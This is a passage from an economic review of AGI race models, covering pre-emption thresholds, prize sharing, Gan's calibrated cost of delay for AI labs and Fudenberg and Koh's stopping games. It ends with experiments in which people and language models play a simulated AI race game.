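*The Suicide Region* (Tan, December 2025, revised May 2026) applies pre-emption to the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Tan starts from real options theory, which deals with investments that a firm can postpone but not undo. In this theory, greater uncertainty usually makes waiting more valuable. Tan asks why the United States and China are nevertheless accelerating while acknowledging that AGI could cause a catastrophe.

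In the model, two states can each deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the system is aligned, which means that its goals match those of its makers, and it creates a value V. The follower receives a share S of this value and the leader keeps the rest. (S in this model is a share, not the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.) If the system is misaligned, each state suffers a loss D. The expected payoffs are

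leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state that compares leading with following can therefore ignore it, however large D is. Leading is better once (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I, which gives the pre-emption threshold:

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π].

A state that had no rival to fear would deploy only if its own payoff were positive. Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives the survival threshold:

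V = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

The social threshold is the value at which the two states' combined payoff is zero. S drops out, because it only divides the gains, and D counts twice:

V = [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π.

Suppose I is 1, D is 10 and the chance of alignment is 80%. If S is 0, the thresholds are 1.25, 3.75 and 6.25. Tan's "suicide region" is the range between the first two. At a value of 2.5, for example, a state expects −1 if it deploys and −2 if its rival does, so it prefers to deploy. Both states would be better off if neither deployed.

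Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike avoids the war altogether. With the same numbers, a state would need a prize of at least 3.75 to strike first. If D rose to 100, the prize would have to be at least 26.25, whereas the pre-emption threshold for AGI would still be 1.25. Because raising D leaves the AGI threshold unchanged, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race simply by persuading states that D is large.

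Sharing the prize changes the comparison. The table lists the payoff ratio for the shares of V, S/(1 − S), next to the thresholds.

| Follower's share S | Payoff ratio ρ | Pre-emption threshold | Survival threshold | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.08 | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 12.5 | 6.82 | 6.25 |

Setting the pre-emption threshold equal to the social threshold gives the critical share:

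S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

In the example, all three thresholds meet at S* = 0.4, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.67. The two payoffs are equal at the pre-emption threshold and add up to zero at the social threshold, so at S* each payoff is zero, which is also the condition for the survival threshold.

When the follower's share S is above S*, each state would rather its rival deploy than deploy itself. If S is 0.45 and V is 10, the leader expects 1.4 and the follower 1.6. This is a waiting game, like that between two firms that can copy each other cheaply, because the follower receives nearly half the value without paying I. Tan suggests setting the share above S* as a margin of safety. But the pre-emption threshold of 12.5 then no longer determines when the states deploy, since either would rather collect 1.4 than have nobody deploy. How long they wait depends on how patient each state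 is.

The critical share rises quickly with the size of the disaster. If D is 100, S* is about 0.49 and ρ must be about 0.95. The critical share also rises as the deployment cost, I, falls. Only the leader bears this cost, so when S is 0 nothing else holds the leader back. AI developers have usually spent most of the money before they deploy. If only 0.1 remained to be paid, the pre-emption threshold without sharing would be 0.125, and S* would again be about 0.49. Tan proposes sharing the prize through a windfall clause, which on these figures would have to divide it almost equally.

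Tan also considers making the leader pay a private penalty for misalignment. With S at 0, the penalty must be 2D, or 20 in the example, to raise the pre-emption threshold to the social one. A share of 0.2 would halve it to 10. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin and thinks the rule more useful for disasters that people survive. In the formula, the leader pays only in the 20% of cases that end in misalignment, but under the proposed arrangement a state would lose its collateral whenever it deployed without a safety certificate. A certain loss of 4 would have the same effect on the decision to deploy as a 20% chance of losing 20.

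Some of the paper's other algebra needs correcting. Proposition 3 in the revised version reverses the sign of the suicide region's width, which should be the survival threshold minus the pre-emption threshold, or 2.5 in the winner-take-all example. At a share of 0.2 the width is slightly larger, about 2.6, so a little sharing moves the region up without narrowing it. The gap between the pre-emption and social thresholds does shrink, from 5 to about 4.2. The condition for the region's existence in Proposition 2 doesn't follow from the thresholds and should be D > S·I / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]. Any positive D therefore creates a suicide region when S is 0, while in the example D must exceed 10 when S is 0.4. Proposition 5 (states deploy before the socially best point) holds only when S is below S*. None of these errors affects the formulas for the thresholds or S*.

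A more important weakness is that the thresholds leave out volatility, the starting point of real-options theory. They are break-even points, and a state with no rival would normally wait beyond break-even to see how V develops and to let safety research continue. Competition may therefore do more harm than the gap between 1.25 and 3.75 suggests.

### When the cost of disaster matters again

Whether D cancels depends on what each state expects the other to do. When V is 2.5, deploying yields −1 and following yields −2, but a state that trusted its rival to wait could also wait and get at least 0. When V is between 1.25 and 3.75, neither state would gain by breaking a pause that it trusted the other to keep. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis attached this condition to a pause. Tan dismisses voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but that seems too hasty for this range. Trust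 would get harder to maintain as V approached 3.75, because above that point a state gains by deploying alone. When V is 5, a state that deployed alone would expect 1 and leave its rival with −2.

D also matters if the rival would deploy later. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research. If the chance is 80% after five years, Tan's formula gives about 85.5% after a sixth. If S is 0 and the rival will deploy in a year, the follower's expected loss is about 1.45 instead of 2, and deploying today is better only if V exceeds about 1.94. If D is 100, V must exceed about 8.1. A larger disaster discourages pre-emption here because deploying first also means deploying sooner, with a less safe system. D cancels only when a state believes its rival is about to deploy anyway.

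Tan says monitoring could remove a state's fear of pre-emption while its rival is still far from being able to deploy. But if monitoring shows that the rival is almost ready, the state could rush to launch an unsafe system to avoid losing. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

The two states must also be equally likely to cause a disaster. Tan relaxes this assumption for a state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If S is 0, its pre-emption threshold becomes

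V = [I − D × (own chance of alignment − rival's chance)] / own chance of alignment.

In the example, a state that puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 75% would deploy at a value of 0.625 instead of 1.25. If it put the rival's chance at 70%, the threshold would be zero. A greater fear of disaster makes such a state deploy earlier, because it sees its own system as the way to prevent a worse one. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and cites statements by the heads of several AI companies as examples.

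Prize sharing may not help in that situation. Suppose the state puts its rival's chance at 65%. Letting the rival go first then adds 1.5 to the state's expected loss from disaster, which is more than the deployment cost of 1. Under Tan's payoffs, the state would rather lead at any value of V, even if the follower received half the prize. By the same calculation, a state that thinks its rival is more careful has reason to wait. In practice, two developers may each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

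Because the game ends at the first deployment, the follower cannot continue its safety research, learn from the leader's mistakes and deploy a better system later, or add a second risk by deploying a worse one. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which both firms keep operating until a disaster, allows this kind of continuing competition.

The follower in Tan's game also gets its share without spending anything. This is reasonable if the leader transfers money under a treaty, but a market share usually requires a product. At S* in the example, where V is 6.25, both states expect 0. If the follower had to spend 1 on its own system after an aligned deployment by the leader, it would expect −0.8 and would again prefer to go first. The second-place payoff would therefore have to be larger to remove that preference.

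Tan assumes that S, the loser's share, is close to 0, arguing that the first AGI would speed up its owner's research so much that the owner would soon hold a decisive strategic advantage. Tan does not measure S, and the chart's dot for today's race is placed inside the suicide region without an estimate of V or D. The acceleration of the United States and China is consistent with the model, but states would also accelerate if they thought V was above the social threshold or considered a disaster unlikely, and then there would be no puzzle for the model to explain.

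Tan's ratio is also narrower than the ratio in some other models, because it compares only shares of V and leaves the value of survival in D. If catastrophe is counted as zero, as in the conversion of Polborn's model, a follower that receives no share of V still has D. With V at 2.5 and D at 10, the leader's prize before the cost of deployment would be 12.5 and the follower's would be 10, so ρ would be 0.8. States in Tan's model still race at that ratio, because whoever moves first is certain to lead and waiting does not reduce the danger from a rival that is about to deploy.

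## A calibrated estimate of what a month's delay costs an AI lab

The timing models use invented hazard rates and launch dates. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead starts from a scenario of how fast AI labs race and how dangerous the race is. He then asks how much a month's head start must be worth to labs that choose to race that fast.

### The stake and the prize

Gan's race covers a "takeoff period" from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Each lab picks one share for capability research and sticks to it, and a larger share lets it finish earlier. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them.

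If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a stake B, its value as a business. One lab also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. In the baseline Π is 3B, so the winner has 4B and each of the others has B. The payoff ratio ρ is therefore 0.25.

A logit rule turns arrival dates into chances of winning. If lab n arrives at date T_n, its chance is

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (the sum of the same term over all labs).

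Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ. With Gan's κ of 0.075, a month raises the odds by about 8% and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. Only the gaps between arrival times matter, so if every lab arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change.

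The ratio of 0.25 compares a loser's payoff with a winner's. The ratio between late and early arrivals is higher because a late lab can still win the prize. With two labs and the same stake and prize, a lab that arrives a year late wins 29% of the time, and its expected payoff before discounting is about 60% of the earlier lab's.

### From a month's head start to the racing hurdle

Set B to 1. Three level labs each expect 1 from the stake and a third of the prize of 3, which makes 2. If one of them arrives a month early, its chance of winning rises by about κp(1 − p), or 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, which is 1.67 percentage points. That is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of what the lab expected. Gan also discounts later income at r = 0.25% a month, so the whole gain is 2.75%. In general, the gain from a month saved is

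r + κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

Here N is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is 0.5 in the baseline. A lab that arrives a month late loses the same 2.75%.

The lab weighs this against safety. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of survival is e^(−H). His baseline has a 75% chance of catastrophe, so H is about 1.39. He assumes each of the three labs contributes a third of the hazard, so a lab that delays alone removes only a third of what all three would remove by delaying together. It delays another month only if a month's delay by all three would cut H by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 0.083. Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle.

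Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the hurdle, and the contest between labs accounts for 7.5. The remaining 0.5 is there because each lab ignores the hazard it creates for the others. If all the labs delayed together, no lab would lose ground and each would count the full benefit, so the hurdle would be 0.25%, about one thirty-third as high.

At the hurdle, a month's delay by all three labs would raise the chance of survival from 25% to about 27.2%. A month's delay by one lab would raise it to 25.7%, just enough to offset that lab's poorer odds and later income.

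### The cost of delay for two level labs

Gan works with the prize share, but his payoffs are easy to convert. For N level labs, the contest part of the monthly cost is κ(N − 1)(1 − ρ)/[N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)]. This is Polborn's expression for the pressure to loosen restrictions, with κ in place of his responsiveness. With two labs and no discounting, it becomes

monthly cost of delay = κ(1 − ρ) / [2(1 + ρ)].

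Gan's paper does not contain this formula or the figures below, which follow from his payoffs by simple arithmetic.

| Payoff ratio ρ | κ = 0.0375 | κ = 0.075 | κ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88% | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.63% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.42% | 0.83% |

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the cost by two thirds. It halves the difference between the prizes, and it also raises the lab's expected payoff before any delay from half of the first prize to three quarters, so a given loss is a smaller share of that payoff.

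For a delay of a few months, the loss is roughly the monthly figure times the number of months. At ρ = 0 and κ = 0.075, a lab that starts level and arrives six months late loses 22% of its expected payoff, close to the 22.5% given by six times 3.75%. These figures assume the labs start level. In a winner-take-all race, a lab with an 80% chance of winning loses 1.5% by delaying a month, while its rival with a 20% chance would lose 6%. At ρ = 0.5, the two losses are about 0.7% and 1%.

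### How fast the labs choose to go

At full speed, the labs in Gan's model put 50% of their computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, and they finish in 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that slows down has more of it for the later stages. Halving the research share to 25% therefore delays the finish by only about four months.

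Each advance in capability adds danger, and so does each month a dangerous system is in use. Safety research steadily reduces both. Each month at the usual 5% share, the labs learn enough to cut all later hazard by about 8%. At full speed, another month's delay cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through this extra knowledge and adds about 0.026 through longer exposure. The net benefit is about 0.083, and Gan chose κ to make the racing hurdle equal to it. The benefit of another month shrinks as the labs slow down, so a lower hurdle leads to a slower race.

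Gan then changes one parameter at a time. With κ fixed, lowering the prize share π to 0.25 gives a payoff ratio of 0.5, and raising it to 0.75 gives a ratio of 0.1.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: three labs, ρ = 0.25, κ = 0.075 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| κ = 0 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| κ halved | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| κ doubled | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
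| ρ = 0.5 | 8.4% | 29.4 | 49% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| One rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The safety share stays at 5%, so research cannot go above 95%. The common rule sets the share that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

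Either doubling ρ to 0.5 or halving κ lowers the racing hurdle to 4.5%. At a ρ of 0.8, which Gan does not simulate, his formula gives a hurdle of about 1.9%. His other results imply a chance of catastrophe between 12% and 33% at that hurdle.

Gan also estimates how much of the extra risk comes from the contest, and the answer depends on which cause he removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing labs and labs under a common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard its own research adds, research falls to 3.1% and risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Racing at 50% requires both the contest and labs that ignore part of the harm they cause, because a lab that ignores two thirds of that harm needs three times as much safety benefit to offset any private gain from speed.

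That also explains most of the effect of adding labs. With B and Π fixed, the monthly cost of delay hardly changes with the number of labs. It is 2.5% with two labs, 2.75% with three, about 2.7% with four and 2.5% with five. But Gan assumes that each lab contributes an equal fraction of a fixed total hazard, and a lab that contributes a fifth has less reason to slow down than one that contributes half. When he fixes the hazard per lab instead, adding labs can reduce each lab's research share, though total risk still rises in his calculations for one to five labs.

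Putting more computing power into safety makes the labs race faster. If every lab has to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the racing labs raise research to the remaining 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord could reduce danger through more safety work, but it doesn't limit speed, so a lab would gain as much as before by arriving early.

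### When one lab holds back

In Gan's model, when one lab holds back slightly, rivals level with it slow down if Π/B is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. In terms of the payoff ratio ρ, they slow down if ρ is below 1/(N − 1)². That limit is 1 with two labs, 0.25 with three (exactly Gan's baseline ρ), and 0.11 with four.

When one lab holds back, its rivals become more likely to win, which affects them in two ways. In a three-lab race, their chances rise from a third towards a half, where an extra month improves a lab's chance the most, so they have more reason to hurry. They also expect a larger payoff, so the same gain matters less to them and they would lose more in a catastrophe. When the prize is small compared with the stake, this second effect is weak and the rivals speed up.

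A good second prize therefore lowers the cost of delay, but it can also make rivals less likely to delay when one lab does. Suppose one of three labs drops out of contention. At ρ = 0.25, the contest part of the monthly cost falls from 2.5% to 2.25% for the other two. At ρ = 0.5 it doesn't change, and at ρ = 0.8 it rises from about 0.38% to 0.42%, so the remaining labs race a little harder.

Gan computes what happens at the baseline if one lab holds back a long way.

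| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If all labs used the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Restraint by one of the three labs achieves less than a third of the risk reduction that the same restraint by all three would, but that lab may not lose much. At a 5% share, it finishes about 14 months after its rivals. Under Gan's formulas, the delay reduces its expected payoff after a safe outcome by about 31%. But the chance of a safe outcome rises from 25% to 35%, so its overall expected payoff falls by only about 3%. At a 0.06% share, its overall payoff would fall by about a fifth. These losses are modest because the scenario is so dangerous. A lab that thought the race fairly safe would expect a smaller safety gain to offset its delay.

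### Publishing findings to remove the head start

A policy can reduce what a lab loses by delaying, without changing ρ, if it stops any lab from getting ahead. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. The labs then work from a shared frontier and arrive together, so each wins the prize with probability 1/N whatever it does. Each lab also affects everyone's arrival and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so it weighs all the danger against the gain from finishing sooner.

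The labs' average research share therefore falls to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule. (Setting κ to 0 while the labs keep their findings private leaves it at 0.33%.) The winner still gets four times as much as a loser, but hurrying no longer improves a lab's chance of winning.

Actual releases would have a weaker effect. If labs published three months late, a lab could gain a head start of up to three months, and the full three months would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.25 at Gan's κ. Labs could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what the domestic labs publish.

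The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) reaches a similar idea while addressing enforcement. It proposes that labs spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, on safety research and publish the resulting code and findings. Auditors would otherwise struggle to tell safety research from capability research. With publication required, a lab that used this share to improve its models would bear the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. Gan's labs have no research costs to share, and they slow down only because they can't get ahead and they bear the full hazard. In practice, the two incentives could reinforce each other.

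### What the calibration rests on

Gan sets κ to the value at which three labs would choose to put 50% of their computing power into research, rather than measuring it directly. The estimate therefore depends on several other numbers being right.

The racing speed determines only the product of κ and the prize share π, so Gan assumes π = 0.5 to get κ = 0.075. The next table shows the κ implied by the same racing speed at other payoff ratios.

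| Payoff ratio ρ | κ needed | Effect of a one-year lead on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.038 | × 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | × 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | × 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | × 350 |

The monthly cost of delay is 2.75% in every row. If labs do race at the assumed speed in a world this dangerous, a better second prize means only that a head start must be more decisive. Market data on how often an early lead lasts could help to judge which row is most realistic and whether the last is plausible at all.

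The assumed racing speed has only a modest effect on κ. Gan gets 0.061 when he fits κ to a research share of 25%, and 0.082 when he fits it to 75%. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts suggest the higher share may be nearer the truth. At least 73% of its spending on computing power was for purposes other than serving paying customers, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The comparable figure in his race model, which includes safety research, is 55%.

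The estimate depends heavily on the assumed level of danger. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. That implies a κ of only about 0.01, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 1.12, and the monthly cost of delay is about 0.6% instead of 2.75%. If the chance of catastrophe is below 12%, discounting and the harm that labs ignore are enough to make them move at the assumed speed or faster, even without a contest.

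Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. He argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff, which is fair if the aim is to describe the real danger. But labs choose their speed according to the danger they believe in. If their leaders hold views like those of the surveyed researchers, we can infer little about κ from a fast race. The labs may be racing because they would lose a lot by arriving late, or because they aren't very worried.

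The danger figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offers them "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and how hard it will be to align AI. The example has an 18-month takeoff, a 75% chance of takeover by AI at full speed, and about a 40% chance if outside assessors limit each company's risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead applies the 40% figure to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. He acknowledges that nobody has measured that productivity. If it were a quarter lower with κ unchanged, the racing labs in his model would put 95% of their computing power into research and face an 89% chance of catastrophe.

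The fit also depends on takeoff length. A 36-month takeoff requires a κ of 0.096. For a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle at 50% research, because the months of exposure that a lab avoids by hurrying are so dangerous that delay adds much less safety.

The race model also leaves out revenue from customers. A lab that cuts research from 50% to 8% has far more computing power to sell, but earns nothing from it in Gan's payoff. This probably makes his cost of delay too high. His paper on compute allocation includes an effect in the other direction, because slower research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research will release when the takeoff ends. For a single regulated lab, Gan finds that slowing research is the less costly way to make room for a little more safety work only if finishing would raise customer services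 by less than about 34%. That paper values services to customers, not the lab's profits, so its result can't be used to work out how far off the monthly cost of 2.75% is.

### When a firm keeps its income after stopping

Continuing income is central to Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026). Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. It still earns profits from the technology it has, though these shrink as its rival pulls ahead. Only pushing the frontier further creates danger, so once both firms have stopped, they earn safe profits permanently.

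Suppose a firm is level with its rival and believes the rival is about to stop. If it continues a moment longer, it raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing everything. It should stop once the percentage gain per unit of time is no greater than the hazard rate:

D_i log π(t, t) ≤ λ(t).

In this formula, π is the flow of profit (not Gan's prize share), t is the level both firms have reached, and λ is the hazard rate. The left side is the proportional increase in a firm's profit from improving its own technology while its rival's stays the same. The discount rate drops out because it affects the gain and the loss equally.

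If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the latest that either stops in any equilibrium is the first date on which this condition holds. A firm that stops on that date knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. The frontier also advances at least as far as it would if only one firm had ever developed anything.

In one of their examples, the firms split a market according to their technology. A firm's share depends on e^(γ × technology), and the market it can sell to grows with its own technology at rate β. For level firms, the left side of the condition is β + γ/2. The γ/2 matches the κ/2 that two level labs lose per month in a winner-take-all version of Gan's race, and β is what better technology would earn even if market shares were fixed. If the hazard rate starts at λ₀ and grows at rate h, the latest stopping date is

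(1/h) × log[(β + γ/2)/λ₀].

The table below uses β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and h = 0.4, values from one of their charts. The time units are arbitrary, and the last two columns apply the example's formulas.

| γ | Latest stopping date | Profit of a firm one unit behind, relative to the leader | Chance of disaster by the latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 27% | 78% |

The firms stop early when the follower keeps most of its income, but they may continue more than three times as long when market share depends strongly on technology. At γ = 1, theory alone allows the frontier to stop at any time between about 1.9 and 3.5. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both firms continue until about 3.5.

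How much a firm loses by stopping first also depends on how quickly its rival notices. In another of their examples, each of two firms expects a payoff of 10, measured relative to its current profits, if both have stopped, and 1.18 if they race forever. A firm that stops while its rival never notices expects 0.74, but if the rival notices and stops after one unit of time on average, the firm expects about 4.7. With that delay, stopping first is worthwhile if the firm thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average delay is longer than 15 units, racing until disaster is an equilibrium even between firms that are certain of each other's rationality.

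Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) lets firms pause while safety research catches up and then start again, so it can estimate how a temporary slowdown affects a firm's payoff. In one case, a leader with a small head start slows to a safe pace until its rival draws level, then resumes racing. If the rival races throughout, this lowers the leader's expected payoff by about 1.5%. If the rival would join it at the safe pace after catching up, slowing down is the leader's best choice. When firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. For intermediate levels of danger, the firms can then keep to the safe pace only if the delay before deployment is short enough.

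## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

The models so far assume that developers work out the payoff of each choice and act on it. Experimenters can check this on a small scale by designing a race and paying participants according to how they do. The stakes are a few pounds and the players don't run companies, so the results are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

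### A race game with private risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turns the race model of Han and colleagues into an online two-player game. Each player represents a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously choose between Safe development, which moves them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Players can see each other's past choices, earnings and progress.

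Each round also pays a small amount, in experimental units worth 2p each:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player with the most steps at the end wins 100 units, and a tie splits the prize. A winner may then lose everything it has earned in the race. The chance of this loss is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that chose Unsafe in two rounds out of three has a 40% chance of losing everything. Only the maximum risk differed between groups of participants.

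The loser gets no prize, but it keeps its round earnings and never faces the draw. In a nine-round race, those earnings total between 5.4 and 16.6 units, or 4% to 14% of what the winner has before the draw. The payoff ratio ρ is therefore low, and the game is close to winner-take-all. In most of the models above, a follower dies in the leader's catastrophe, but here the loser is completely protected from it.

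The next table gives a player's expected total for fixed plans over an average race, using formulas from Fernández Domingos and Han.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better plan whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, if Safe and Unsafe are the only two plans, a player should choose the one they expect the rival to choose.

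At 90%, a player who chooses Safe in the first round and then copies its rival will finish half a step behind a rival that always chooses Unsafe. Second place is then worth more than first, with an expected payoff of 16.6 units compared with about 12 for the winner after the draw. Fernández Domingos and Han find that this copying plan is the only equilibrium among the four simple strategies they compare.

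### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The fixed plans in the table may partly explain why these rates were so close, since the best reply to each plan is the same at both risk levels.

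Participants in the 10% version, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other two groups is barely significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). The groups also differed in nationality. About 69% of participants in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. In regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and risk appetite, the effect of the maximum risk is no longer significant.

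Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other predictors of Unsafe play. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The table gives the main coefficients, with positive numbers meaning more Unsafe play. A coefficient of 0.64, for example, would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

| Predictor | Simple regression | With interactions | Interactions and first-round choice | Registered mixed model |
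|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.106 (p < 0.1) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Own last choice was Unsafe | 0.022 (not significant) | −0.173 (not significant) | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |

People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. This is the best-supported result, but it too has a p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold in the mixed model, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. Part of the association probably arises because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout.

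The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The negative coefficients in the second row apply when both players have just chosen Safe, and only one of the three is significant at the 0.05 level. If the player last chose Unsafe and the rival last chose Safe, the third regression implies that each step ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play (−0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170). The simple regression, which averages over these situations, also has a small positive coefficient. However, Unsafe is faster, so people who like to play it tend to get ahead, and this would partly hide any real tendency to take risks when behind.

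Players who are behind may also choose Unsafe simply for the extra payoff, rather than because they fear falling behind or plan to catch up. Unsafe pays 1.4 units more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival does, and a player who goes on to lose never faces the draw. Someone with little hope of winning therefore has little to lose by choosing Unsafe. A real AI developer in second place would have more to lose if its careless system could cause a disaster by itself.

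### Falling behind in patent-race experiments

In experiments on ordinary patent races, where speed costs money, participants who fall behind don't generally speed up. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a race model by Harris and Vickers in which the leader should invest more than the follower. Leaders did so only when followers were a long way behind. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, as the model predicts, but investment rose with progress in general, so they may not have been responding to the close race. The gap between players mostly did not affect investment in the predicted way, and Zizzo concludes that the theory gets only limited support.

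The theory's predictions are more accurate in Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. Two players invest 0, 1 or 2 units of effort each period until one reaches a target level of knowledge. The winner takes the prize and the loser gets nothing, but both pay for their effort. In equilibrium, players who are level both invest 2, while a player two or more points behind gives up and the leader invests only 1. The participants behaved roughly like this. Average effort was highest when players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers.

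A follower in this race has to pay to stay in, and with no second prize, that money is wasted if it loses. In the AI race game, the follower earns more by going faster. So a low second-place payoff can lead a follower either to give up or to act recklessly, depending on whether going faster costs money or adds risk. For AI developers it does both, and a developer that is short of money could well respond to being behind by cutting safety work, which saves money as well as time.

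Kassab and Xie also let players learn from each other. If both invest in a period, each gains an extra point of knowledge, and participants invested more after periods in which this happened. In Reinganum's model, better payoffs for imitators reduce effort. The results probably differ because her imitators collect their payoff without working, while Kassab and Xie's players learn from a rival only when they invest themselves. Naudé and Dimitri's intermediate prize also encourages effort because a team has to work for it.

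Kassab and Xie review two older experiments that are relevant to pauses and to product-market competition. Silipo (2005) let players choose between cooperating on research and working alone. Players who started in the same position were more likely to cooperate than players who started in different positions, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger product-market competition made level firms invest more and lagging firms invest less.

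### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the AI race game with the same payoffs and the same three risk levels. The models were OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and three from Google's Gemini Flash line. Each model played against itself and supplied 60 player histories, two from each race, which the paper compares with 340 human histories.

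Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The rate was lower for GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%), and higher for the three Gemini models (73% to 83%). For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also report the rate of Unsafe play at each risk level, based on ten races each. The human figures below leave out the first round.

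| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
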